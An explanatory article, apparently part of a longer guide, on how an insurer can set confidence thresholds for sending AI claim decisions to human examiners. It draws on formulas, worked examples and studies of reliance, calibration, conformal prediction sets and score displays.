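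$$rC > h + r(1-d)C + (1-r)fC$$

Dividing by *C* and collecting the terms with *r* on one side gives

$$r > \frac{h/C + f}{d + f}$$

If the examiner is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, *d* equals *a* and *f* equals 1 − *a*. The denominator is then 1, and the formula reduces to the basic rule.

The table uses the insurer's earlier figures, with a wrong decision costing as much as 50 reviews. The last column shows the total cost of the 1,000 past decisions, measured in reviews, at that row's threshold.

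| Examiner | *d* | *f* | Threshold (error risk) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the scores well | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7% | 2,900 |
| Over-relies on the AI | 0.60 | 0.05 | 10.8% | 4,913 |
| Under-relies on the AI | 0.95 | 0.15 | 15.5% | 3,825 |
| Does both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 27.5% | 6,300 |

The threshold is much more sensitive to *f* than to *d*. Starting from the first row, a one-point rise in false overturns raises the threshold by about 0.9 points, while a one-point drop in the catch rate raises it by less than 0.1. Most cases near a low threshold are correct, so a higher rate of false overturns affects nearly all of them, while a lower catch rate affects only the few that are wrong.

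The examiner in the last row is the one who got 83 of 300 escalated claims wrong. Using that single error rate, the basic rule put the threshold at about 30%. The separate rates give 27.5%, because this examiner's accuracy rises from 69% on decisions marked 60% to 74% on decisions marked 80%, where the AI is right more often.

### Why worse understanding means fewer reviews

Under the formula, an insurer that finds its examiners misreading the scores should send them fewer cases, even though sending more might seem safer. Examiners who misread the scores correct fewer errors or create more new ones, so each review is worth less and fewer cases justify its cost.

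Yu and colleagues found the same in their simulations of river-temperature warnings. When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, a rule designed for a perfect reviewer escalated 44.0% of days, with a loss equivalent to 1.99 reviews a day. A rule that used the reviewer's actual accuracy escalated 36.8% of days and reduced the loss to 1.56.

Raising the threshold only limits the cost of over-reliance. In the insurer's sample, the same 300 claims go to an examiner in all four rows of the table, since no score has an error risk between 7% and 30%, but the total cost more than doubles from the first row to the last. If the over-reliant examiners also reviewed the 400 decisions marked 93%, the cost would rise by the equivalent of another 490 reviews, which the correct threshold avoids. Restoring their catch rate to 95% would save the equivalent of about 2,000 reviews, or $40,000 per thousand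 claims at $20 a review. The insurer should therefore treat a high calculated threshold mainly as a sign that the review needs work, not as a reason to stop reviewing.

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer from the examiner when the AI is unsure. Suppose an examiner who decides a claim from scratch takes twice as long as a reviewer and is right 90% of the time. Each claim then costs 2 for the examiner's time plus 0.1 × 50 for expected errors, or 7 in total. The over-reliant examiner's reviews, counting the errors that remain, cost about 13 each on decisions marked 60% and almost 9 each on those marked 80%, so deciding all 300 claims from scratch would be cheaper. If the AI is often wrong on some kind of claim even when its confidence is high, the same calculation may show that it is better not to automate those claims at all.

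Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reached a similar conclusion in a study of radiologists, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and didn't allow for its overlap with their own. Unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give most cases to either a person alone or the AI alone, and few to a person with the AI's help.

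#### Refusals and payments

When the two kinds of error have different costs, a misreading matters more on one side. Let *C*₁ be the cost if the AI's answer is wrong, and *C*₂ the cost if the examiner wrongly replaces it with the opposite answer. The threshold becomes

$$r > \frac{h + fC_2}{dC_1 + fC_2}$$

In the earlier example, a wrong refusal costs as much as 100 reviews and a wrong payment as much as 10. With *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.05, refusals should go to review above a 1.6% risk of error and payments above 41%. Over-reliance raises these thresholds to 2.5% and 55%, and under-reliance to 2.6% and 65%. Refusals remain worth reviewing almost regardless of how well examiners read the scores. But if the AI picks the more probable of two answers, its risk of error never exceeds 50%, so no payment is worth reviewing under either kind of misreading.

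### When the customer also catches errors

So far the formula assumes that nobody corrects a decision that skips review. A policyholder may dispute a wrong refusal, and the insurer may then put it right. Let *u* be the share of wrong unescalated decisions that end users catch in this way. The expected cost without a review falls to *r*(1 − *u*)*C*, and the threshold becomes

$$r > \frac{h/C + f}{d - u + f}$$

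This holds as long as *u* is smaller than *d* + *f*. If *u* is larger, customers do the job better than the examiner, and no case is worth escalating.

Suppose *d* is 0.95, *f* is 0.05 and policyholders catch half of the wrong decisions, so *u* is 0.5. The threshold is then 14%. If the letter sounds so confident that most policyholders assume the refusal is right, and *u* drops to 0.1, the threshold falls to 7.8%. The insurer should then escalate more cases, because policyholders will catch fewer of its mistakes.

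Misplaced trust therefore raises the threshold when the examiner has it and lowers the threshold when the customer does. If an inflated score misleads both, so that *d* falls to 0.60 and *u* to 0.1, the threshold drops from 14% to 12.7%. An insurer that looked only at the threshold would see almost no change, even though both of its safeguards had become much weaker.

The formula counts no harm from an error that a policyholder catches, although the family has waited for its money and somebody has handled the complaint. It also leaves out correct decisions that policyholders dispute. Counting those disputes would lower the threshold, provided that policyholders stop disputing a decision once an examiner has confirmed it. Finally, the formula assumes that policyholders accept whatever an examiner has approved. If they questioned reviewed decisions as often as unreviewed ones, the thresholds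 would be 9% and 7.2% instead of 14% and 7.8%, so the correction would go in the same direction but be much smaller.

Nobody seems to have measured *u* for insurance letters, but the limited evidence on chatbots suggests that it is low. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites earlier research which found that users rarely checked a language model's answers systematically, and that references, even fabricated ones, made answers more convincing.

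*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged whether an AI's answers were correct, with half of the answers wrong. They accepted more answers as correct when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. The study's measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That differs from the share of wrong answers that people catch, but one can be worked out from the other:

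$$u = 1 - \frac{\text{false trust} \times \text{share accepted}}{\text{share wrong}}$$

If people accept 70% of the answers, 40% of the accepted answers are wrong, and half of all answers are wrong, then *u* is 1 − 0.28/0.5, or 44%. This is an upper limit for a policyholder, because someone who suspects an error still has to write to the insurer.

An average *u* can also hide large differences between customers. If half of them catch 50% of errors and the rest catch 10%, the average of 30% gives a threshold of 10%. That is too low for the first group, who are confident about complaining, and too high for the second, who trust official letters and would bear most of the uncorrected mistakes.

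### When people decide for themselves what to check

Many workplaces have no routing rule. An employee sees each answer with its score and decides whether to check it or pass it to a specialist. The threshold is then an instruction, such as "check any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right", and the employee applies it to the probability they think the score means.

The log-odds curve that describes how people read scores can be run backwards to predict when they will start checking. If the instruction names a probability *t*, checking starts below the stated score *c* for which

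$$\log\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{1}{w}\left(\log\frac{t}{1-t} - b\right)$$

Li and Steyvers estimated starting values of *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. If someone is told to check answers scored below 80%, the log-odds of that threshold are 1.39. Subtracting 0.60 and dividing by 0.69 gives 1.14, or a stated score of about 76%. Answers scored between 76% and 80% therefore go unchecked, because they seem more reliable than they are. The error reverses at the top of the scale, where someone told to check answers below 95% checks those below about 97%, and so reviews some unnecessarily.

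| Instruction: check if less likely to be right than | Average reader starts checking below a stated score of | Instruction that would produce the intended cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 83% |
| 90% | 91% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% | 93% |

These corrections are small, and the insurer can avoid the problem by having the instruction refer to the number on the screen ("check if the score is below 80"). An employee then only has to compare two numbers, which software can also do. The curve matters when people act on an impression of reliability, for instance because the instruction is vague or they have stopped looking at it.

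A fixed bias would be simpler to correct. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyses AI agents that decide when to ask a person, and proves that an agent whose estimates are all too high by the same amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. An agent told to ask below 95%, with estimates five points too high, in effect asks below 90%. The human curve bends, so the correction for people depends on the threshold and changes sign at about 87%.

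Differences between readers are a more serious problem. If *b* is 0.60 and readers are told to check answers below 80%, a reader whose *w* is 0.3 checks those with a stated probability below 93%, while one whose *w* is 1.5 checks only those below 63%. A reader whose *w* is zero sees every answer as about 65% reliable and checks them all. Raising the instructed threshold to 83% for everyone would help the average reader but few others.

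### Catch rates that change with the score

The formulas treat *d* and *f* as fixed, but a reviewer may be good on one range of scores and poor on another. The insurer can drop this assumption by measuring how accurate reviewed decisions are at each score. A case should then go to review if

$$\text{accuracy with review} - \text{accuracy of the AI} > \frac{h}{C}$$

If a review costs 1/50 as much as an error, it is worth doing only when the examiner is right at least two percentage points more often than the AI on cases with that score.

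Agarwal and colleagues based their method on this kind of measurement. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each as true or false. Participants saw a calibrated AI estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and they could search the web. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people were right less often than if they had followed it. The best rule was therefore to let the AI decide those cases and give people the ones in between.

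This calculation treated reviews as free, so the two boundaries, at an AI error risk of 31% to 33%, are above zero only because people make mistakes. With *h* at zero, the threshold is *f*/(*d* + *f*), so people at these boundaries corrected errors about twice as often as they spoiled correct answers.

The researchers then tried several rules on 2,000 new participants and compared the results with what the first stage had predicted.

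| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, without its estimates | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident; otherwise people, with its estimates | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the actual result, which is good evidence that an organisation can measure its reviewers first and then calculate the threshold. The best rule beat both people and the AI, which would have scored 73.3% on its own. Seeing the AI's estimate made almost no difference on the cases that people decided.

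A perfectly rational reader would never do worse than the AI, because they could always follow it. If reviews were free, such a reader should review every case, so all the benefit of automation in this experiment came from human error. Misreading the score was a small part of that error. The researchers estimated that correcting people's excessive faith in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting how they weighed the AI's estimate would add 0.1. This split depends on a model of how people combine evidence, and it wasn't part of the pre-registered analysis. Still, teaching an insurer's examiners exactly what 80% means could leave the right threshold almost unchanged.

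### Differences between people, and learning

Professionals may not make the same mistakes as amateurs. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted the same simple model to both groups, the weight on the AI's log-odds was 0.8 for their participants and 0.26 for the radiologists in the earlier study. The weight on people's own information was 1.6 for the participants and 0.87 for the radiologists. Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent. The groups may differ because experts know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Because of this difference, a claims department can't use a curve from an online experiment for its own staff.

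Tailoring thresholds to people's understanding added little predicted accuracy in the fact-checking data. Under the best common rule, people who had answered more of the comprehension questions correctly had a predicted accuracy of 76.0%, against 74.2% for the rest. Giving each group its own thresholds added only 0.2 and 0.1 points, respectively. Moving a threshold slightly from its best value has little effect because it reassigns only cases that the person and the AI judge about equally well. A separate threshold is more likely to help with an examiner who is far from the average, such as one who reads the scale backwards.

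Learning can change the threshold substantially. In Li and Steyvers's standard condition, participants began by accepting 72% of the AI's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. By the last ten trials, they accepted 90% and 18%. So *d* rose from 0.52 to 0.82 and *f* fell from 0.28 to 0.10. With *h*/*C* at 0.02, the threshold would fall from 37.5% to 13%.

This only illustrates the scale. The participants had no information except the score, so they couldn't have told right answers from wrong ones with the same score. A reviewer who has only the score adds nothing to a rule that already uses it.

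Learning also limits corrections that alter the number people see. Since participants in the fact-checking study didn't respond strongly enough to confident estimates, a designer might exaggerate them, for example by showing 100% whenever the AI's estimate is 75% or more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7% if people kept taking the numbers at face value. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest estimates, because exaggeration discards information. The researchers didn't test these predictions on participants. An insurer that corrects for the log-odds curve should expect the same problem, since the curve it measured in January may no longer apply in June.

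### When a new threshold changes the reviewer

Moving the threshold changes the mix of decisions reviewers see, which can change the share of errors they catch. At the insurer, 38% of the decisions in the review queue are wrong when the confidence threshold is 90%. Raising the threshold to 95% adds the 400 decisions marked 93% to the queue and lowers the share of wrong decisions to 20%. A catch rate measured at the 90% threshold may therefore not hold at 95%.

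*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 226 people, who classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. An AI had passed these images on to people. Some participants got an even mix, and others got 90% of one kind. People were right about 72% of smooth galaxies in the even mix, but only 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. They also did worse on galaxies that were not smooth when those were the most common kind.

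This is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a run of identical answers. In the uneven groups, the longer the run, the more likely people were to be wrong when they finally switched. The participants were amateurs who got no feedback, and the explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. Still, the insurer can't predict even the direction of the change. An examiner who has approved twelve claims in a row might stop looking for problems, or might overturn the thirteenth because a rejection seems due.

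Queues do become lopsided in practice. In the same study, three deferral methods each deferred 10% of a set of chest X-rays overall, but between 38% and 48% of the X-rays that showed a particular condition. Only about 3% of the training images showed that condition.

Reviewers may also behave differently because they know how the rule works. Agarwal and colleagues considered a rule under which the AI decides only the statements it rates as probably true and people judge the rest. They predicted that people would be right on 61.2% of their cases if they behaved as before, and on 65.3% if they took into account that those statements were more likely to be false.

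More flags can also weaken the response to each one. Raji and Liu simulated this with data from the Wisconsin trial of risk scores, using cut-offs from 3 to 6 for recommending stricter conditions. At lower cut-offs the tool raised more flags, and showing the tool to the judge had less effect on decisions. The simulation assumed that judges respond less to each flag when there are more of them, so real judges might behave differently.

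Such a response can cost more than the extra reviews save. Suppose that adding the 400 decisions marked 93% tires the insurer's good examiners and lowers their catch rate from 95% to 85% across the whole queue. The total cost rises from 2,900 to 3,615, even though the added reviews roughly break even under the threshold formula. Of that increase, 140 comes from the added claims and 575 from errors that the examiners used to catch among the 300 claims they were already reviewing. The formula leaves out this second part because it assumes that adding a case doesn't affect how well the others are reviewed.

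*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds this decline into the escalation rule. Its method, FALCON, predicts how a reviewer's accuracy falls over a session and sends fewer cases to tired reviewers. It outperformed existing methods at every level of workload, but the study used simulated reviewers and assumed that every case tired them equally. An insurer would have to replace that assumption with data from its own records, since a disputed flood claim presumably tires an examiner more than a broken-window claim.

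Customers could also respond to a new threshold. If the insurer announces that people now check every doubtful decision, customers may trust the unchecked decisions more and dispute fewer of them. That would lower *u* and therefore the threshold.

### A procedure for setting the threshold

Because all of these numbers affect each other, an organisation has to measure them, calculate a threshold, try it and check the results, then start again when something changes.

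The insurer first needs to measure the AI's actual error rate at each score, and how often its examiners catch the AI's errors and overturn its correct decisions on escalated claims, separately for refusals and payments. A test of the examiners shows whether a poor catch rate comes from misreading the score. The insurer should measure the rates themselves during ordinary work, for instance by mixing past claims with known answers into the queue.

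These estimates will be rough. In the earlier example, examiners wrongly changed 37 of 185 correct decisions, or 20%, with a margin of error of about six points. That margin alone puts the threshold anywhere from 22% to 33%. The decisions marked 80% have an error risk of 30%, which falls within that range, so the insurer can't tell from this sample whether reviewing them is worthwhile. It would find out faster by collecting more data on false overturns than on the catch rate.

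The insurer should then calculate the threshold using only part of its records. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing a threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on cases that played no part in the choice. In that test, the lower end of the margin of error has to be above the target, not just the average result. If the threshold fails and the organisation adjusts it, the next test needs new cases, because the adjustment may work only on the old ones.

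The method was tested on 16 AI agents that audited hospital records, with 750 cases. Two agents had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to meet a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second only 29.6%. The calculation assumed a success rate for the human review. To make that assumption visible, the method also reports the lowest success rate at which the system would still pass.

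The insurer can calculate a similar minimum catch rate. Suppose it wants no more than 60 wrong decisions per thousand. With the threshold at 90% confidence, 37 wrong decisions get through without review, and examiners add about 9 more by wrongly changing 5% of the correct decisions they review. That leaves room to miss at most 14 of the 115 errors they see, so they must catch at least 88%. A department that knows its examiners catch 60% can tell that it won't meet this target, whatever threshold the formula gives as the cheapest.

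#### The pilot

A pilot shows how examiners respond to the new threshold in real work. Some examiners should use the new threshold for all of their claims, and others should keep the old one. If each examiner used both, habits formed under one would affect their work under the other.

Raji and Liu calculate how much this can distort the result. Suppose the rate at which judges follow an algorithm's recommendations rises steadily from 40% when they see them in almost no cases to 80% when they see them in every case, and that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 points. If a trial showed recommendations in half of each judge's cases, the measured effect would be 12 points, while the effect of full use would be 16. If people instead respond less as warnings pile up, a trial of this kind exaggerates the effect. Keeping each examiner in one group for all their cases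 avoids both problems, but each group needs several examiners. Otherwise, the difference between groups may only reflect that one examiner was better to begin with.

#### Auditing the decisions nobody reviewed

The insurer also has to keep auditing a random sample of unreviewed decisions. The auditors should decide each claim without seeing the AI's answer or score. If they see "93%" on the screen, the audit will partly measure their trust in that number.

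Auditors make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, those mistakes can swamp the result. At the insurer, 37 of the 700 unreviewed decisions are wrong, or 5.3%. Auditors with a catch rate of 95% and a false-overturn rate of 5% would disagree with about 9.8% of the decisions, so the AI would appear to be almost twice as error-prone as it is. The true rate can be recovered with

$$r = \frac{\text{share of disagreements} - f}{d - f}$$

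which gives (0.098 − 0.05)/0.90, or 5.3%. The correction depends heavily on knowing *f*, so a second opinion on each disagreement is safer.

The audit is also the only good way to estimate *u*. Complaint records show how many errors policyholders caught, but not how many they let pass. If the insurer audits decisions a few months old, it can count the wrong ones that policyholders had already disputed, and then correct the rest.

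#### When to start again

The old measurements can become wrong when the model, the screen, the kinds of claim or the threshold changes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol with web access replaced GPT-4o, the model in their experiment. If people responded to the new model's estimates as they had to the old model's, the boundaries would stay at 33% and 69%, but the share of statements sent to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%. The best rule would then beat full automation by 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. An insurer in that position might find that its threshold is still correct but the savings no longer cover the cost of its reviewers.

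## Changing the display or training people instead of moving the threshold

If an insurer's examiners read a stated 60% as 70%, the insurer can adjust its threshold to allow for the misreading, or try to correct it by rewording the score, showing it as a picture, training the examiners or changing the number they see. Researchers who test such remedies mostly measure how often people answer correctly or agree with the AI, and seldom ask them what they think the score means. People have liked some displays that did not help them decide.

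### Frequencies instead of percentages

The examiner's screen could say "7 of 100 such decisions are wrong" instead of "93% confidence". This format, called a natural frequency, gives a count of cases instead of a percentage. It tells the reader which cases the number covers, which many people misunderstood about rain forecasts. The insurer would also have to check its records to get the counts right. Of the decisions marked 60%, for example, 55 in 100 are wrong, not the 40 that the percentage implies.

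Cao, Liu and Huang tested this format on skin cancer screening in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024). Members of the public judged 15 photographs of moles, saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 12 of the 15. Participants saw either no measure of uncertainty, a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a calibrated frequency.

Calibrating the percentage made no significant difference to how people relied on the AI. Turning it into a frequency helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately and made their first opinion influence their final one less. More appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee better decisions, though. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which frequencies helped people calibrate their trust in an AI without making their decisions more accurate.

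The result for calibrated percentages is weak evidence against calibration, since the correction only lowered the calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06 on 50 test images. No participants saw uncalibrated frequencies, so the experiment can't show how the frequency format affects people's response to a poorly calibrated score. It might make the score more convincing. Participants also tended to prefer false alarms to missed cancers, and changing the wording of the score wouldn't remove that preference.

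### Adding words to the number

The insurer could print a phrase and a number together, such as "This refusal is probably right. Of 100 such decisions, 70 are right." The number should narrow the range of probabilities that readers attach to the phrase, which was typically more than 20 percentage points wide in the seven-language study. The phrase helps people who don't know whether 70 is a lot. This wording also makes clear that the number is about whether the refusal is right, which "70% confidence" doesn't.

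A longer explanation of the number may add little. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, includes an experiment in which 208 people acted as fact-checkers. The experiment also appeared separately as *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026). For each of eight claims, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, as a percentage, and could open two documents the AI had based the verdict on. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research, which is much like deciding whether to escalate.

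One group read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, including which passages agreed or conflicted and how they affected the AI's certainty. A second group read an explanation of the verdict. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage.

| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
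| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Reported reliance on the AI (10–50) | 32.0 | 33.9 | 33.4 |
| Rating of the explanation's helpfulness (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was significant. Participants rated the explanations as more helpful than the bare sentence, but when given explanations they made similar decisions and read less of the evidence. Some found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and hard to follow.

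The percentage did influence people, who used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Favoring high-certainty verdicts couldn't improve their decisions, because the researchers had given right and wrong verdicts high certainty equally often. The percentage also came from how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible verdicts, so "31% certainty" did not mean a 31% chance of being right.

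These null results don't prove that explaining uncertainty is useless, because a study with about 70 people in each group could easily have missed a small effect. Participants could also open the evidence with one click on the same screen, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier studies that Sun cites, only 10–28% of people checked sources that an AI had linked to. The experiment had no group with ordinary links, so the comparison is loose. Still, an insurer might get more from putting the exclusion clause beside the decision than from adding a paragraph about why the score is 80%.

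### Pictures of uncertainty

A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as dots stacked along a scale. If there are 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. When an AI estimates the cost of repairing a kitchen and 3 of the 20 dots lie above the policy's $10,000 limit, the examiner can count them to find that the chance of exceeding the limit is 15%. Hospital staff in the nurse-scheduling study had to compare the widths of shaded bands instead of counting dots, but many looked at the height.

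The format suits quantities that can take many values. A yes-or-no decision has only one probability, so its picture would be something like a grid of 100 squares with 7 coloured in. The grid shows the same natural frequency as the sentence, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to help much more.

A more detailed display can also mislead. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, red shading on uncertain words made people agree with the AI more often. Part of the problem may have been what the shading measured. The score for each word was one minus the probability that the model gave it, and an unusual phrase can have a low probability even when the fact it states is certain. For example, an examiner could see "notwithstanding" shaded red while a wrong "not covered" was left unshaded.

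### A set of possible answers

Conformal prediction replaces the AI's single answer with a set of possible answers. The designer chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time, and the method adjusts the sets to meet that rate.

Suppose the insurer's system chooses between "covered", "partly covered" and "not covered", and gives a probability for each. The insurer takes 99 past claims with known answers and writes down, for each one, one minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. A high number means that the system missed badly. The insurer sorts the 99 numbers from low to high and takes the one at position

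$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where *n* is the number of past claims, α is the acceptable rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. If the 90th number is 0.70, the set for a new claim will contain every answer with a probability above 30%. A claim with probabilities of 93%, 5% and 2% gets one answer. A claim with 48%, 35% and 17% gets two, and the examiner can see that the system is undecided between them.

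On average, at least 90% of the sets will contain the right answer, even if the system's probabilities are poorly calibrated. This guarantee requires new claims to resemble the old ones. It also holds only across all claims together, so it may fail for a particular kind of claim or for the largest sets.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested conformal sets on 450 people. The tasks were naming an object seen for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and saying what kind of thing a name refers to. People worked either without help, with the AI's three most likely answers, or with a conformal set that contained the right answer about as often as those three answers did.

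The researchers report effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Values around 0.5 count as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Task | Conformal sets against no help | Conformal sets against three fixed answers | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.8 | 0.5 | 83% |
| Emotions | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| Names | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91% |

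These gains in decisions are among the clearest for any display, though they can look more modest in percentage terms. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three fixed answers. The AI alone would have been more accurate than both groups, as it also was on names. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and they didn't consistently make people faster.

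*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compares conformal sets with confidence scores, which is the comparison an insurer needs when choosing between them. In the study, 600 people labeled photographs with no help, with the AI's top answer and its score, with its top ten answers and their scores, or with a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people using the sets were no more accurate than people using the scored answers, and sometimes less. On photographs that the researchers had blurred or covered with artificial snow, people using the sets were more accurate, because the AI's scores had become unreliable. Participants were willing to pay about the same for every display, so their preferences were a poor guide to which one helped.

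The sets can also grow too large to use. For more than 1,000 of 25,000 ordinary photographs, the set had over 100 labels. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. An examiner who has a calibrated probability and knows how bad each error would be can work out which decision has the lowest expected loss. But a set such as "covered or partly covered" doesn't show which label is more likely, or by how much.

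For a yes-or-no decision, a conformal set amounts to a confidence threshold. The set contains both answers whenever the AI's confidence is below some cut-off, so sending those cases to an examiner is ordinary escalation, except that the cut-off comes from a target error rate rather than from costs.

The guarantee is easy to misread. Under the insurer's 90% rule, 300 of the 1,000 decisions would have both answers in the set, so those sets can't be wrong. All 37 misses are among the 700 single answers. An insurer could truthfully say that 96.3% of its sets contain the right answer, even though 5.3% of the single answers are wrong and a policyholder only ever sees a single answer.

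### Practice, and deciding before seeing the score

In Li and Steyvers's dot-counting experiment, people learned to correct a misleading score over 50 trials when they were told immediately whether the AI was right. An insurer could train examiners the same way on old claims, but practice is a slow way to learn a success rate. Suppose an examiner sees 20 decisions marked 80%, and the AI is typically right on 70% of such decisions. The examiner's estimate of the success rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, twice the 10-point gap they are meant to notice. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 300 cases. It is quicker to show the actual success rate on the screen and use practice to teach examiners which evidence in a file justifies overruling the AI.

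Recognising that a score is too high isn't enough either, because people may then reject more of the AI's correct advice, as they did in the experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues.

Another approach is to hide the AI's answer and score until the examiner has recorded a decision. The examiner can then judge the file without being influenced by the AI's answer, and notice any disagreement when it appears. According to Cao and colleagues, earlier studies found that delaying the AI's suggestion significantly reduced over-reliance on wrong advice. The study of physicians and heart sounds found no such benefit when the AI failed completely.

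People who answer before seeing advice may also stick with their answer when they shouldn't. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), participants answered two-choice questions before seeing advice. When dating paintings, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after advice that was right 90% of the time. Across four tasks, people shifted their answers noticeably only about half the time. No group saw the advice first, so some of this reluctance may have causes other than answering early.

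Hiding the answer therefore makes most sense where the examiner has a good chance of being more accurate than the AI. At the insurer, the AI is right on only 62% of the claims in the review queue, so ignoring good advice does less harm there than it would on decisions marked 99%. Hiding only the score would help less, because an examiner who has seen "not covered" is already anchored to that answer.

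### Showing a different number

All these remedies leave the score as it is or make it more accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked whether a less accurate score could produce better decisions. Their "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated. They trained a model on thousands of responses to predict when a person would change an answer after seeing advice, and by how much. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers, using the formula

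$$\log\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

where *c* is the original confidence in the recommended answer, at least 50%, and *c*′ is the number on the screen. A larger α stretches the differences between scores, and β raises them all. The recommended answer never changes. With α = 1 and β = 1, for instance, 60% would become 80% and 93% would become 97%.

The best version made the advice look more confident than it was. In a test in the United States, new participants were more accurate on nearly all of the four tasks than with unaltered scores. In Britain, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for recognising cities, or 5.2 overall. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the results from both countries.

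This seems to contradict the finding by Li, Yang and colleagues that overconfident scores reduced the benefit of advice. The most likely explanation is that Vodrahalli and colleagues used advice that was much more accurate than the participants. The advice was right more often than participants were on their own on every task, and the gain in the simulations grew from 0.7 points with 75% accurate advice to 3.1 points with 85% accurate advice. When people give too little weight to advice that is better than their own judgment, almost anything that makes them rely on it more will help.

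This approach would work badly in an insurer's review queue, because examiners there see the claims on which the AI is weakest. Only 45% of the decisions marked 60% are right, so displaying 80% for them would make examiners trust the AI more when they most need to doubt it.

#### Is it acceptable?

The best argument for adjusting the number is that an accurate score can still leave a reader with a false belief. If an examiner reads every 90% as 80%, showing 95% may give them a more accurate idea of the risk than showing 90%. The probability the examiner acts on is what matters for the claim. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the adjustment as a nudge for people who don't fully take in what a figure like 0.7 implies.

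They also acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. A person who sees "95%" will usually assume it is the system's own estimate. If the same number then reaches the complaints department or appears in a letter to a policyholder, it will mislead people whose interpretation of it nobody measured.

The correction also assumes that everyone misreads scores in the same way. Raising the displayed score increases overconfidence in a reader who already treats 90% as almost certain, and it moves the estimate of someone who reads the scale backwards further from the truth. The insurer could fit a correction to each examiner, but two colleagues discussing a claim would then see different scores for it.

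Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions and treated their behaviour as fixed, but examiners who see outcomes will start to discount an inflated score. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerated estimates would then perform slightly worse than undistorted ones. The insurer would have to keep changing the distortion as its examiners adjusted. Replacing "60%" with the 45% that the records support avoids these problems, because examiners who learn from outcomes will find that the number is right.

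### Scores that allow for the reviewer's own opinion

Even a perfectly calibrated score can be hard to combine with what the examiner already thinks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) explain why in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Suppose 400 claims fall into four equal groups, according to the AI's predicted probability of cover and which way the examiner leans before seeing that prediction.

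| AI's probability of cover | Examiner leans towards refusing | Examiner leans towards paying |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 of 100 covered | 70 of 100 covered |
| 60% | 80 of 100 covered | 40 of 100 covered |

The AI is calibrated, since 80 of the 200 claims it scores at 40% are covered, and 120 of the 200 at 60%. The examiner's opinion is also slightly informative. But when the AI's score is 60% and the examiner favours paying, most of the claims are not covered. Perhaps staged claims come with immaculate paperwork, which both raises the AI's score and persuades the examiner.

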